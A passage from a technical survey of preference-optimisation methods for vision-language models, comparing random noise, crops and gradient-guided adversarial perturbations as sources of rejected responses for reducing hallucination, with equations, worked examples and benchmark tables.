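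BPO samples a whole answer under the noise and pairs it with the dataset's answer on the original image. MBPO later adopted this arrangement. BPO gets a second kind of negative by having Vicuna, the language model inside LLaVA, rewrite correct answers to include errors that would be common in reality. The training data come from about 168,000 examples in three public datasets.

On MM-Vet, a benchmark of varied questions about images, BPO raised the score of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 31.7 to 36.8. On Object HalBench, which tests image descriptions for invented objects, the share of responses with a hallucination fell from 45.9 to 31.9 percent. Supervised training on the preferred responses alone reached 33.3 on MM-Vet, so the negatives account for much of the gain.

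Pi and colleagues also isolated the effect of the noise. The MM-Vet score was 32.4 with negatives that the model wrote from the clean image and 34.3 with negatives it wrote from the noisy one. The noise therefore added 1.9 points on this single benchmark.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues later trained newer models on the public BPO and POVID datasets. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share of hallucinated responses on Object HalBench fell from 14.1 percent to 9.9 percent with BPO's data and to 10.5 percent with POVID's. With Qwen2-VL-7B, it fell from 10.9 percent to 8.7 percent with BPO's data but rose to 11.6 percent with POVID's. These results provide little evidence about the effect of noise in POVID, because POVID generates its noise-based negatives during training and a fixed dataset would not normally contain them. BPO's negatives came from LLaVA and may not resemble a Qwen model's mistakes.

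### When preference training ignores the image

A model trained on preference pairs with images can lower its loss without using the images, by learning to recognise better text. In *MDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens by training Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small vision-language model, on 10,000 preference pairs, once with the images and once without them. On MMHalBench, where GPT-4 scores answers to questions about images on a scale from zero to six, the model trained without images did about as well as the other, or slightly better. Wang and colleagues call this fault unconditional preference, because the learned preference does not depend on the image.

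Their method, mDPO, adds a loss in which only the image differs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CoPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid I,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid I,q)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid I_{\text{crop}},q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid I_{\text{crop}},q)}\right)$$

Conditional preference optimization (CoPO) uses the same correct response $y_w$ in both terms. The negative example is the randomly cropped image $I_{\text{crop}}$, so the method doesn't require a generated wrong answer.

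Suppose training has raised the log-ratio of the chosen response to +1 and lowered that of the rejected response to −4, but the chosen response's log-ratio has also risen to +1 on the cropped image. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ordinary DPO margin is 0.5, and its loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.47. The new loss is still 0.69 because its margin is $0.1 - 0.1 = 0$. The model can reduce it only by making the response depend more on the full image. As in AdPO, the $Z$ terms do not cancel, because the two inputs differ.

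A third loss, the anchor, penalises the model when the chosen response becomes less probable than under the reference model. This counters DPO's tendency to lower the probabilities of both responses. mDPO minimises the sum of the three losses.

Bunny scored 2.11 on MMHalBench before training, 2.28 after DPO and 2.96 after mDPO. The share of its Object HalBench responses with a hallucination was 43.0 percent before training, 44.3 percent after DPO and 27.0 percent after mDPO. Removing the image comparison from mDPO lowered the MMHalBench score to 2.36, and removing the anchor lowered it to 2.50. The largest gain came on questions with a false premise about the picture, where DPO scored 1.50 and mDPO scored 4.17.

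Some of the improvement may come from models mentioning fewer of the objects in an image. On AMBER, a benchmark that lists the objects in each image, Bunny mentioned 75.6 percent of them before mDPO training and 67.4 percent after. LLaVA-1.5-7B showed no such drop, yet the share of its Object HalBench responses with hallucinations still fell from 54.7 percent to 35.7 percent.

Wang and colleagues also compared four ways of making the rejected image for Bunny:

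| Rejected image | MMHalBench score (higher is better) | Object HalBench responses with a hallucination (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| A random other image | 2.81 | 40.7% |
| Crop, 0–20% | 2.96 | 27.0% |
| Crop, 20–50% | 2.92 | 33.7% |
| MoCo v2 augmentation | 2.82 | 32.3% |

The augmentations in MoCo v2, a method for training image encoders, include colour changes and blurring and are meant to leave the content recognisable. Wang and colleagues argue that images altered this way may not be clearly worse than the originals, while a random image is too easy to tell apart from the original. The best negative keeps only part of the original's information.

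It is unclear whether a crop of 0–20 percent keeps or removes that much of the image. If it keeps at most a fifth, the best setting is the harsher of the two crops, and if it removes at most a fifth, it is the milder one. The table therefore supports an intermediate level of damage but does not establish what that level is.

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025) builds on mDPO. It compares original images with distorted ones, each paired with the same correct response, and also uses ordinary text pairs.

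### Choosing what to hide and checking the result

A random crop may miss the object that the question is about. *P²-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using the model's attention, the internal weights that indicate which parts of the image influence each word. It finds the region the model attends to most while answering and creates two altered inputs. One adds an enlarged view of the region to the original image, and the model's answer to this input becomes the chosen response. The other mildly erases the region, and the model's answer to that becomes the rejected response. The method targets the perturbation without a gradient, because it uses the model to choose the region but not to decide how to change the pixels.

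Zhang and colleagues make a second pair with Gaussian noise over the whole image. The noisy image yields the rejected response. For the chosen one they combine the scores (logits) that the model gives each candidate token with the clean and the noisy image:

$$(1+\lambda)\,\text{logit}_{\text{clean}} - \lambda\,\text{logit}_{\text{noisy}}$$

Suppose "bear" scores 3.0 with the clean image and 1.0 with the noisy one, while "person" scores 2.5 with both. With $\lambda = 1$, the combined scores are 5.0 and 2.5, so "bear" leads "person" by 2.5 instead of 0.5. The formula favours words whose support comes from the picture. Only words that are already plausible with the clean image can be chosen.

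The loss scores the erasure pair on the original image, but it scores both responses of the noise pair on the noisy image, so the model learns to prefer the better answer even when the image is poor. Another loss, similar to mDPO's, rewards the model when the chosen response is more probable with the enlarged view than with the region erased.

Zhang and colleagues filter the resulting pairs rather than relying only on the strength of the corruption. Both responses must have low perplexity, meaning that the model assigns their wording a reasonably high probability, and the difference between their log-probabilities must lie between a lower and an upper limit. The upper limit removes pairs in which the rejected response is already far less probable than the chosen one. Neither test checks the facts, so a fluent and correct response can still be the rejected one.

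In an ablation with LLaVA-1.5-7B, 29.3 percent of AMBER responses contained a hallucination after training with the full method, compared with 33.6 percent without the noise pairs, 34.7 percent without the erasure pairs and 36.4 percent before training. Both kinds of corruption seem to help, but the full method's rate is 26.7 percent in the same paper's main results, and that 2.6-point gap makes differences of a few points hard to interpret. DPO on human corrections gave 34.5 percent.

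*HII-DPO* (2026) uses a more drastic corruption that removes or masks one whole object, so the object's size sets the strength of the corruption. The remaining scene may still lead the model to mention the missing object, as a table laid for dinner might suggest a fork. GroundingDINO, a detector that looks for objects named in text, checks the entities in each response. A response that names an entity the detector cannot find counts as a hallucination and becomes a rejected response.

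The chosen and rejected responses in *HII-DPO* share an opening and diverge at one sentence, so the correct parts of a long description do not count as negatives. Both responses come from the model being trained, and the loss uses the image with the object removed. Of the methods in this section, this one deals most directly with false negatives, but if its detector, GroundingDINO, misses an object in the image, a correct sentence becomes a rejected one.

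### Noise as augmentation

Developers can also use noise for data augmentation, which alters an input without changing the correct answer so that the model learns from more varied examples. For instance, a noisy diagram of a triangle still shows the same triangle, so a correct calculation of its area should receive the same reward as before.

*NoisyRollout* (Liu, Ni et al., 2025) applies this idea to visual reasoning, mostly in geometry and school mathematics. For each problem, Qwen2.5-VL-7B writes six answers from the clean image and six from an image with Gaussian noise. A program scores each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and GRPO computes the advantages over all twelve together. As in MBPO, the model then learns from the answers as if it had written them all from the clean image.

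Suppose five answers to the clean image and two to the noisy image are correct. All seven receive the same positive advantage, so the two from the noisy image also become more probable. POVID or BPO would have treated those two as dispreferred because of the noise.

Liu, Ni and colleagues also tried subtracting a small amount, such as 0.1, from the reward of every answer written from a noisy image, but training soon diverged. By their account, the model learned to distinguish noisy answers from clean ones instead of improving its perception. The experiment used reinforcement learning on mathematics, so the result may not carry over to DPO. But it illustrates a general risk of labelling responses by their origin, because the model can then lower its loss by using any feature that reveals the origin.

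With the noise strength falling gradually during training, the average accuracy on five benchmarks outside the training set rose from 57.2 percent with ordinary GRPO to 59.2. The gain ranged from 1.2 to 2.0 points across four random seeds, which makes it better supported than most results in this area. The initial strength mattered a great deal:

| Initial noise steps | Accuracy on the training dataset's test set | Average on five other benchmarks |
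|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.4% | 57.2% |
| 300 | 53.4% | 57.7% |
| 500 | 54.9% | 59.2% |
| 550 | 39.6% | 57.7% |
| 600 | Training diverged | Training diverged |

POVID also uses 500 steps, but the two settings match only if each step adds the same amount of noise in both. Liu, Ni and colleagues got their best results on a second dataset with a starting point of 450.

Augmentation needs images that still support the correct answer. Cropping and rotation removed critical information, so the answers consistently earned no reward and training diverged. The same loss of information made cropping the best choice in mDPO, which needs an image that no longer fully supports the correct answer.

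### Too little damage and too much

If the corruption is too weak, the model still answers correctly and the pair contains a false negative. In BPO, where both responses share the original image, an answer identical to the chosen one does no harm, but training makes a correct answer in different words less probable. Pi and colleagues acknowledge that they do not filter out low-quality pairs. In mDPO, if the crop still contains everything the response mentions, the loss penalises the model for a correct description.

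If the corruption is too strong, the answer no longer resembles a mistake the model would make on a clean image. In POVID's example with the knife, adding more noise made "pixel" the most probable next word, because the model was describing the noise. Training against "pixel" would do little to stop the model from describing a fork that isn't in the image.

The answer can also become vague. Liu, Xiong and colleagues, who compare random noise with gradient-guided perturbations, asked two models to name the main historical landmarks in a picture covered with random noise. Qwen2-VL-7B answered that the image contained a castle, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave a general description of stone structures and a tower. Neither named a landmark. The picture may well have shown a castle, so a vague answer can be a false negative too. Using such an answer as the rejected response would mainly teach the model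 to be more specific, which could even encourage it to guess.

No single strength avoids both failures for every question. Noise that makes a shop sign in a photograph illegible may leave a bear in the same photograph recognisable. The model then has to guess what the sign says but can still answer a question about the bear correctly, and that correct answer enters the training data as a negative. Stronger noise would hide the bear, but when asked about the sign, the model might then only comment on the picture quality.

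## Why might a gradient-guided perturbation give a better negative than a random one?

The argument for using the gradient has two steps. First, a gradient-guided perturbation of the image makes the correct answer much less probable than random noise within the same size limit does. For small perturbations, this is close to a mathematical fact. Second, the resulting wrong answer is supposed to be a hard negative, a wrong response to which the model itself assigns high probability, and hard negatives are supposed to teach the model more. This second step is much less certain, because making the correct answer improbable does little to determine which wrong answer replaces it.

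### The effect of a small perturbation on the loss

Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss $J$ with respect to an image's $n$ pixel values. If $\delta$ is a small change to the image, then to first order

$$J(x+\delta) \approx J(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\,\delta_i$$

FGSM sets each $\delta_i$ to $\epsilon$ with the sign of $g_i$, so the loss rises by $\epsilon\sum_i|g_i|$, which is $\epsilon$ times the L1 norm of the gradient, $\|g\|_1$. If the signs are random instead, the change in loss has mean zero and standard deviation $\epsilon\sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}$, which is $\epsilon$ times the L2 norm, $\|g\|_2$.

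The advantage of the gradient is therefore the ratio $\|g\|_1/\|g\|_2$. It reaches its maximum, $\sqrt{n}$, when all entries have the same magnitude. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, that maximum is about 388. Real gradients are less even. If the entries followed a normal distribution, the ratio would be about 310, and if only one percent of them were nonzero, all with the same magnitude, it would be about 39.

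Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, every entry of the gradient has size 0.001, and each pixel value can change by at most 2/255. The sign-gradient change raises the loss by about 1.18, which cuts the probability of the correct answer to less than a third of what it was. A random change of the same size typically raises or lowers the loss by 0.003.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, prove this result for any way of measuring the size of a perturbation. They also correct Goodfellow and colleagues' estimate that the damage from an attack grows in proportion to the number of inputs. The damage grows only with the square root of that number, because developers normally give neurons with more inputs smaller initial weights. By the same reasoning, the typical effect of random noise does not grow at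 all, so the correction leaves the ratio between the two unchanged.

In *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) found that adversarial perturbation was far better than random noise at regularising a text classifier (protecting it from overfitting). They trained a network to tell positive film reviews from negative ones while perturbing its word embeddings. The error rate was 7.39 percent without perturbation, 7.20 percent with random noise and 6.21 percent with gradient-guided perturbation. A variant that also used unlabelled reviews reached 5.91 percent, against 6.78 percent for noise on the same reviews. Miyato and colleagues say this is because an average noise vector in a high-dimensional space is almost at right angles to the gradient. Their classifier learned to give the same correct label despite the perturbation, so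 the experiment doesn't show which perturbation would produce better wrong answers.

### Large budgets and many steps

The first-order formula is exact only for infinitely small changes. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the first-order term dominated at the budgets they tested, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) presents evidence against the linear explanation. Many networks are piecewise linear, and if that explanation were right, an image and its adversarial version would lie on the same linear piece. In practice they lay on different pieces, and the network was more non-linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. Both findings can be true, since the path between the two images may cross many pieces without the average slope changing much. Still, the slope at the original image becomes less reliable as a guide as the budget grows.

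For this reason, a model trained on images from a one-step attack can undergo catastrophic overfitting, in which it suddenly loses its resistance to PGD while still resisting the one-step attack. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) links this collapse to a loss of local linearity, and *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) reports that the error of the linear approximation jumps at the moment of collapse. According to *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), earlier experiments found the problem at budgets above 6/255 for plain FGSM and above 9/255 for FGSM with a random starting point. PGD works better because it recomputes the gradient at every step, but the figure of 388 then describes only the first of MBPO's 20 steps.

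Random noise also becomes more effective as it gets stronger. At second order, random signs change the loss by an average of $\tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon^2\sum_i H_{ii}$, where $H_{ii}$ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards along pixel value $i$. If the sum is positive, noise raises the loss on average, by an amount that grows with the square of the budget $\epsilon$. POVID and BPO get wrong answers from noise because they use strong noise.

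A comparison at equal budgets therefore does not show which method gives better negatives, because a developer can increase the random noise. With the gradient, a developer can get a wrong answer from an image that a person would still find clear. This matters for AdPO, which trains on the altered image. MBPO discards that image, so a smaller perturbation helps only if it produces a more useful negative.

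### The DPO gradient and its weight

Goodfellow and colleagues compare adversarial training to searching among noisy inputs for the hardest ones. A hard input is not the same as a hard negative, however, and the DPO gradient shows what a hard negative would have to contribute. Write $M = \beta\rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta\rho_\theta(x,y_l)$ for the margin of a pair, so that its loss is $-\log\sigma(M)$. The derivative of this loss with respect to $M$ is $-\sigma(-M)$. Since the reference model is frozen, only the trained model's log-probabilities change with the parameters, and the chain rule gives

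$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-M)\,\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\Big]$$

The bracket sets the direction of the update, and $\sigma(-M)$ is the weight of the pair. When training begins, the model is identical to the reference model, so every margin is zero and every pair has a weight of $\sigma(0) = 0.5$. A pair whose rejected response has a log-probability of −20 starts with the same weight as one whose rejected response has a log-probability of −200, because the weight depends on how much the probabilities of the two responses have changed relative to the reference model, not on how probable the responses are.

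A hard negative therefore starts with no more weight than an easy one in DPO. In MBPO it can't gain more weight later either, because the advantages stay at +1 and −1. If hard negatives help, it must be because of the direction of the update or how long a pair keeps contributing.

A single word can illustrate the effect of the direction. In POVID's example, the correct next word is "plate". Suppose that on the clean image the model gives "plate" a probability of 0.5, "fork" 0.4 and all other words together 0.1, with almost nothing for "pixel". For one position with the same preceding text, the bracket in the DPO gradient raises the score (logit) of the preferred word and lowers that of the rejected word by the same amount, however probable the two words are. If that amount is 0.5 and "fork" is the rejected word, the probability of "fork" falls from 0.40 to 0.21 and that of "plate" rises to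 0.71. If "pixel" is rejected instead, "fork" still has a probability of 0.30 and "plate" reaches only 0.62. Both pairs have the same weight, but lowering the score of a word that already had almost no probability does less to correct the model's real mistake, "fork".

This example assumes that each word's score can change independently. In a real network, the scores depend on shared parameters, so training against one wrong word also changes the scores of others.

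A second possible advantage is that the margin grows slowly when the two responses are similar, because the gradients in the bracket largely cancel. Suppose training uses one pair at a time, in very small steps, and the length of the bracket stays constant. The margin then grows at a rate proportional to $\sigma(-M)$ times the squared length of the bracket. If this squared length is ten times as large for an easy pair as for a hard one, the hard pair's weight is still 0.39 when the easy pair's has fallen to 0.10. The easy pair moves the parameters about three times as far per step at the start, but by this point the hard pair moves them slightly further.

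A negative response can be "hard" because the model assigns it high probability or because it resembles the preferred response. High probability gives the update more to correct, while resemblance keeps the pair contributing to training for longer but weakens each early update. Attacking the image does not guarantee that the response will have either property.

### Which responses should training reject?

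Most developers choose rejected responses by rules of thumb, such as taking the lowest-rated candidate. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*, derive a rule from statistics instead. The 2025 preprint of the same work begins with a probability distribution over responses:

$$p_\theta(y\mid x) = \frac{\mu(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(\beta\rho_\theta(x,y)\big)}{Z_\theta(x)}$$

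Here $\mu$ is a proposal distribution, the source of candidate responses, and $Z_\theta(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training should make the preferred response probable under $p_\theta$, which means minimising $-\beta\rho_\theta(x,y_w) + \log Z_\theta(x)$. Like the $Z$ of the DPO derivation, $Z_\theta$ is a sum over all possible responses and is too large to compute, so Chen and colleagues estimate it from a sample. If the sample consists of the preferred response and one other, the result is exactly the DPO loss. On this reading, the rejected response is used to estimate $Z_\theta$.

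The gradient of $\log Z_\theta$ is an average over $p_\theta$, so the rejected response used to estimate it should ideally be sampled from $p_\theta$. MC-PO, a method from Chen and colleagues, approximates this by taking several candidates and selecting one with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta\rho_\theta)$. They call the selected responses hard negatives and argue that these produce larger updates, because the DPO weight is larger when the rejected response has the higher log-ratio. But the log-ratios are all zero at the start of training, so MC-PO initially selects at random. Even later, it only mildly favors candidates with high log-ratios if $\beta$ is small. At $\beta = 0.1$, a candidate with a log-ratio of +5 is only 2.7 times as likely to be selected as one with −5.

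Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on a dataset with several ranked responses per prompt, then measured how often a judge model preferred its answers to GPT-4's. MC-PO won 35.8 percent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 and 63.8 percent on Arena-Hard, while DPO with randomly chosen negatives won 33.7 and 60.3 percent. Always choosing the candidate with the lowest weight gave worse and less stable results. When all the candidates came from the model being trained, the gain over DPO on Arena-Hard was only 0.8 points, which Chen and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety among the candidates. Perturbed images might supply that variety, but these experiments used only text.

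Won and Kim, in *A Closed-Form Expression for Unalignment*, a course project from 2025, ask which rejected responses would lead DPO to a particular target model $\pi^*$. They assume that the preferred responses come from the reference model, and find that the rejected ones must then follow the distribution

$$\pi_l(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi^*(y)}\right)^{\beta}$$

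Suppose the reference model gives three possible responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the target probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. With $\beta = 1$, the rejected responses should occur with probabilities of about 0.30, 0.37 and 0.33, so the response the target favours most should be rejected least often. With $\beta = 0.1$, the probabilities are 0.48, 0.31 and 0.21, almost the same as the reference model's.

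Won and Kim confirmed the formula in a small synthetic experiment. They also trained GPT-2 to be less toxic, then used the original and trained models to sample text from the formula. This text had an average toxicity score of 0.66, compared with 0.50 for text from the original model and 0.21 for text from the trained one. The formula is of limited use for generating training data because it requires the target model, which isn't available before training. Its assumption about preferred responses also fails for MBPO, which takes them from a dataset.

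When $\beta$ is small, both theories imply roughly that the rejected responses should resemble what the model ordinarily writes, but include somewhat more of the responses that training should suppress. Neither theory supports choosing the most extreme error available. A perturbation should therefore make the model's usual mistakes more frequent rather than produce a new kind of mistake.

In *A Gradient Analysis Framework for Rewarding Good and Penalizing Bad Examples*, Tuan and Wang (2024) analyze how DPO changes the probabilities of individual words in a pair of responses. Where the responses have different words, DPO moves probability from the rejected word to the preferred one and leaves other words nearly unchanged. Where they have the same word, Tuan and Wang's approximation implies that DPO raises its probability while the rejected response is more probable, and lowers it once the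 preferred response is more probable. If the two responses are about equally probable, the model learns almost nothing from the shared word.

When two responses to the same input begin with the same words, the gradients for those words cancel, so training affects shared words only where they appear after the texts diverge. Tuan and Wang conclude that DPO is suitable when the two responses differ clearly in probability and some loss of probability is acceptable, which is a reason for caution with very close pairs.

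### When the preferred response also becomes less probable

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) studies likelihood displacement, in which the preferred response becomes less probable even as the DPO loss falls. This is harmless if the probability moves to other good responses, but it can also move to responses with the opposite meaning.

Each run of their simplest experiment used one prompt and two one-word answers. They trained OLMo-1B, a small language model, to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs with different prompts, and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and the words that became more likely included "No" and "Never".

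Suppose, for example, that the model represents each word by two numbers, one for how strongly the word denies something and one for how emphatic it is. Let "No" be (2, 0), "Never" (3, 1) and "Yes" (−2, 0). Training to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the model's internal state in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is (−1, −1). Each word's score changes by the inner product of its vector with this direction, which is −2 for "No", −4 for "Never" and +2 for "Yes". The margin between "No" and "Never" grows, which lowers the loss, but only the score of "Yes" rises. This happens because "Never" is the stronger denial, so moving away from it also moves the state away from denial.

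For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a score that predicts displacement. Let $h_w$ be the sum of the model's internal vectors over all positions of the preferred response, and $h_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle h_w, h_l\rangle - \|h_w\|^2$$

A high score means that the two responses are similar in the way that causes displacement. Razin and colleagues divided two public preference datasets into groups by this score and trained on each separately. Preferred responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the groups with the lowest scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement in these datasets, but length did matter, as pairs with high scores often had a rejected response longer than the preferred one.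 Perturbation methods could accidentally create this problem if, for instance, a model's response to an altered image is longer than the dataset's response to the original.

In a larger experiment, Razin and colleagues used DPO to try to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse harmful requests more often. The model wrote two responses to each request. For over 70 percent of requests both were refusals, so DPO trained the model to prefer one refusal to another. Training lowered the refusal rate on the training requests from 74.4 to 33.4 percent. Training on only the five percent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised the refusal rate instead. Adding a loss that directly raises the probability of the preferred response also raised the refusal rate, but by less.

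In an extreme case of the same danger, Chen and colleagues made rejected responses by swapping two tokens of the preferred response. After DPO on these pairs, Llama-3.1-8B won 1.1 percent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 23.6 percent when they chose the rejected response at random from a set that included the swapped one. Using MC-PO to choose from the same set gave 29.0 percent.

These results count against the idea that the closest negative is the best one. They also suggest that displacement is a greater risk for methods that produce very close pairs, such as POVID, which changes only individual words of the preferred response. AdPO's two descriptions come from the same model and may also be close if the attack is weak, although its AIO term directly raises the probability of the clean description. MBPO pairs a dataset's answer with the model's own, which probably makes displacement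 less likely but introduces differences in style. A stronger attack should generally reduce the risk of displacement by moving the rejected answer further from the preferred one.

### Errors the model would not otherwise make

A stronger attack raises the opposite worry, that it causes mistakes the model would never make on an ordinary photograph. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial inputs are unlikely to occur naturally, but defend using them because they expose flaws in what the model has learned. But their remark is about inputs, and a preference pair trains the model on responses. An unnatural image may still lead to an ordinary mistake, such as naming an object that often appears in similar scenes.

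The objection is most serious for MBPO and B-APO, which score the rejected response on the original input. PGD finds an image on which the wrong answer is probable, but training depends on how probable that answer is on the clean image. If it is very improbable there, rejecting it resembles rejecting "pixel" in the example above, and the model's usual mistakes keep most of their probability. Very strong noise causes the same problem, but an attack can produce such an answer with a small perturbation, so the answer may not be a natural mistake even if the image still looks normal.

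The objection is weaker for AdPO and Adversary-aware DPO. Both methods aim to make models resist attacks, so the mistakes a model makes under attack are the ones they need to correct.

For the methods that discard the altered image, developers could test the objection with little compute. They could measure the average log-probability per token of each rejected answer on the clean image and compare it with that of wrong answers the model writes without perturbation. If the attacked answers were far less probable, the attack would be producing errors that the model hardly ever makes. Developers could then apply the two limits that Zhang and colleagues use to filter pairs in P²-DPO to gradient-guided negatives. The upper limit would remove unnatural errors, and the lower one would remove pairs close enough to risk displacement.

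## Does targeting reduce hallucination and reliance on language priors?

Liu, Xiong and colleagues do not report how probable their answers from attacked images are given the clean images. They did train the same models once with rejected answers from images altered by PGD and once with rejected answers from images covered in Gaussian noise. The PGD negatives reduced invented objects about four times as much as the Gaussian-noise negatives, but results on most other measures were nearly the same.

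### How the benchmarks count hallucinations

Most of this evidence relies on CHAIR, a pair of measures that compare the objects in a model's description with those in the image:

$$\text{CHAIR}_S = \frac{\text{descriptions with an invented object}}{\text{all descriptions}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_I = \frac{\text{invented objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}$$

Suppose ten descriptions mention 50 objects in total. One description invents one object, another invents three, and the rest are correct. CHAIR$_S$ is then 20 percent and CHAIR$_I$ is 8 percent. The Object HalBench figures given earlier for BPO and mDPO are CHAIR$_S$ values.

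Shorter descriptions tend to score better on CHAIR$_S$ because they mention fewer objects. If each object a model mentions has a 2 percent chance of being invented, independently of the others, 18 percent of descriptions with ten objects will contain an invention, but only 10 percent of those with five. To counter this, AMBER also reports coverage, the share of an image's objects that the model mentions. Its "Cog" score counts invented objects that people would also expect in such a scene, so it comes closest of these measures to testing the language prior.

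In MBPO's tests on MMHalBench, GPT-4o scored each answer and judged whether it contained a hallucination. The benchmark has 96 questions, so one answer changes the hallucination rate by about one percentage point, and small differences mean little.

### PGD against Gaussian noise

These are the results for the two Qwen models before training, after training with random negatives, and after training with PGD negatives. None of these runs included the multiple-choice and yes/no questions that the full method adds.

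| Measure | Qwen2-VL-7B, before | Random | PGD | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before | Random | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIR$_S$ (lower is better) | 10.9 | 10.2 | 7.8 | 14.1 | 12.4 | 7.5 |
| CHAIR$_I$ (lower is better) | 5.9 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 6.9 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| MMHalBench hallucination rate (lower is better) | 34% | 36% | 33% | 42% | 38% | 38% |
| MMHalBench score | 3.50 | 3.54 | 3.50 | 3.68 | 3.57 | 3.56 |
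| MM-Vet | 57.9 | 58.5 | 59.8 | 62.2 | 61.5 | 61.3 |
| MMStar | 57.1 | 57.8 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 62.1 | 62.1 |
| MMBench | 78.9 | 78.6 | 78.8 | 83.2 | 83.4 | 83.3 |
| AI2D | 80.4 | 80.6 | 80.5 | 82.6 | 82.6 | 82.5 |
| MME, perception | 1692.7 | 1684.8 | 1697.6 | 1680.1 | 1688.4 | 1693.5 |
| MME, cognition | 628.2 | 623.5 | 635.7 | 643.5 | 635.0 | 650.7 |

Random-noise negatives lowered CHAIR$_S$ by 0.7 points on Qwen2-VL and 1.7 on Qwen2.5-VL, while PGD negatives lowered it by 3.1 and 6.6. Random noise therefore achieved about a quarter of the PGD reduction on both models. The share was larger on CHAIR$_I$, at about half on Qwen2-VL and a third on Qwen2.5-VL.

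On Qwen2.5-VL, PGD negatives lowered CHAIR$_S$ by 47 percent and CHAIR$_I$ by 41 percent. Liu, Xiong and colleagues don't report coverage, so the trained models may have mentioned fewer objects, but that is unlikely to explain the whole reduction. Mentioning fewer objects lowers CHAIR$_I$, the share of mentioned objects that are invented, only if the omitted objects were more likely than the others to be invented.

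Targeting did not help on several other benchmarks. On Qwen2.5-VL, both kinds of negative lowered the MM-Vet and MMHalBench scores, and PGD did very slightly worse than noise on each. Scores on AI2D, which tests understanding of school science diagrams, hardly changed in any run. Liu, Xiong and colleagues conclude that preference learning of this kind does not add factual knowledge. PGD did better than noise on both parts of MME, a set of yes/no questions, but by at most 2 percent of the maximum score, which is 2,000 for perception and 800 for cognition.

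The full method reached a CHAIR$_S$ of 7.5 on Qwen2-VL and 6.4 on Qwen2.5-VL. Training on only the multiple-choice and yes/no questions, with no altered images, reached 8.5 and 9.1. Its MM-Vet scores, 61.0 and 63.0, were higher than those from training with PGD negatives. So about 2,000 ordinary questions with checkable answers gave around three quarters of the CHAIR$_S$ reduction from PGD negatives. Random noise did worse than training on these questions alone, so it is a weak baseline.

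BPO's public data are a tougher comparison. PGD beats training on them by only 0.9 points for Qwen2-VL and 2.4 for Qwen2.5-VL, even though BPO's negatives came from a different model, LLaVA.

### How far can the comparison be trusted?

Liu, Xiong and colleagues report no repeated runs, so the effect of chance in training is unknown. The limited size of the test adds further uncertainty. If Object HalBench scored 300 descriptions, the standard error of the difference between PGD and noise would be about 2.3 points on Qwen2-VL and 2.4 on Qwen2.5-VL. The observed differences are 2.4 and 4.9 points, or about one and two standard errors. The true standard errors are probably somewhat smaller, because both versions of a model describe the same images. Still, chance alone could easily explain the Qwen2-VL result, so the evidence that targeting helps comes mainly from Qwen2.5-VL and from the agreement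 between the two models.

The second difficulty is that the random noise and the PGD perturbation may differ greatly in size. The noise has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, but the paper doesn't give the scale of the pixel values. Such noise would be almost invisible if pixels range from 0 to 255, but its standard deviation would equal the full pixel range if they range from 0 to 1. The paper doesn't give the PGD budget either.

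The examples suggest that the random noise was too weak to produce wrong answers, at least for some questions. Given the dog photograph with this noise, Qwen2-VL answered that the dog was riding in a car and looking outside with its mouth open, and Qwen2.5-VL described a dog looking out of a moving vehicle with its tongue out. These "rejected" answers are largely correct, because both place the dog in a vehicle, as the chosen answer does. Under the attack, Qwen2.5-VL answered that the dog was on a leash in the street, which is as wrong as Qwen2-VL's answer about the stroller.

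If many of the random negatives were like this, the experiment compared wrong answers with false negatives. The result would then support ensuring that rejected answers are wrong, which a developer could also do by using stronger noise or checking the answers. It would not show that wrong answers found through the gradient train a model better than those found through noise. Liu, Xiong and colleagues don't report how many of the rejected answers in each dataset were correct, which would distinguish the two explanations.

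### Weaker attacks did better

In their appendix, Liu, Xiong and colleagues vary the attack on Qwen2-VL-7B while keeping the training the same:

| PGD steps | Step size | CHAIR$_S$ | CHAIR$_I$ | MMHalBench hallucination rate | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 10.9 | 5.9 | 34% | 57.9 |
| 5 | 4/255 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 40% | 60.0 |
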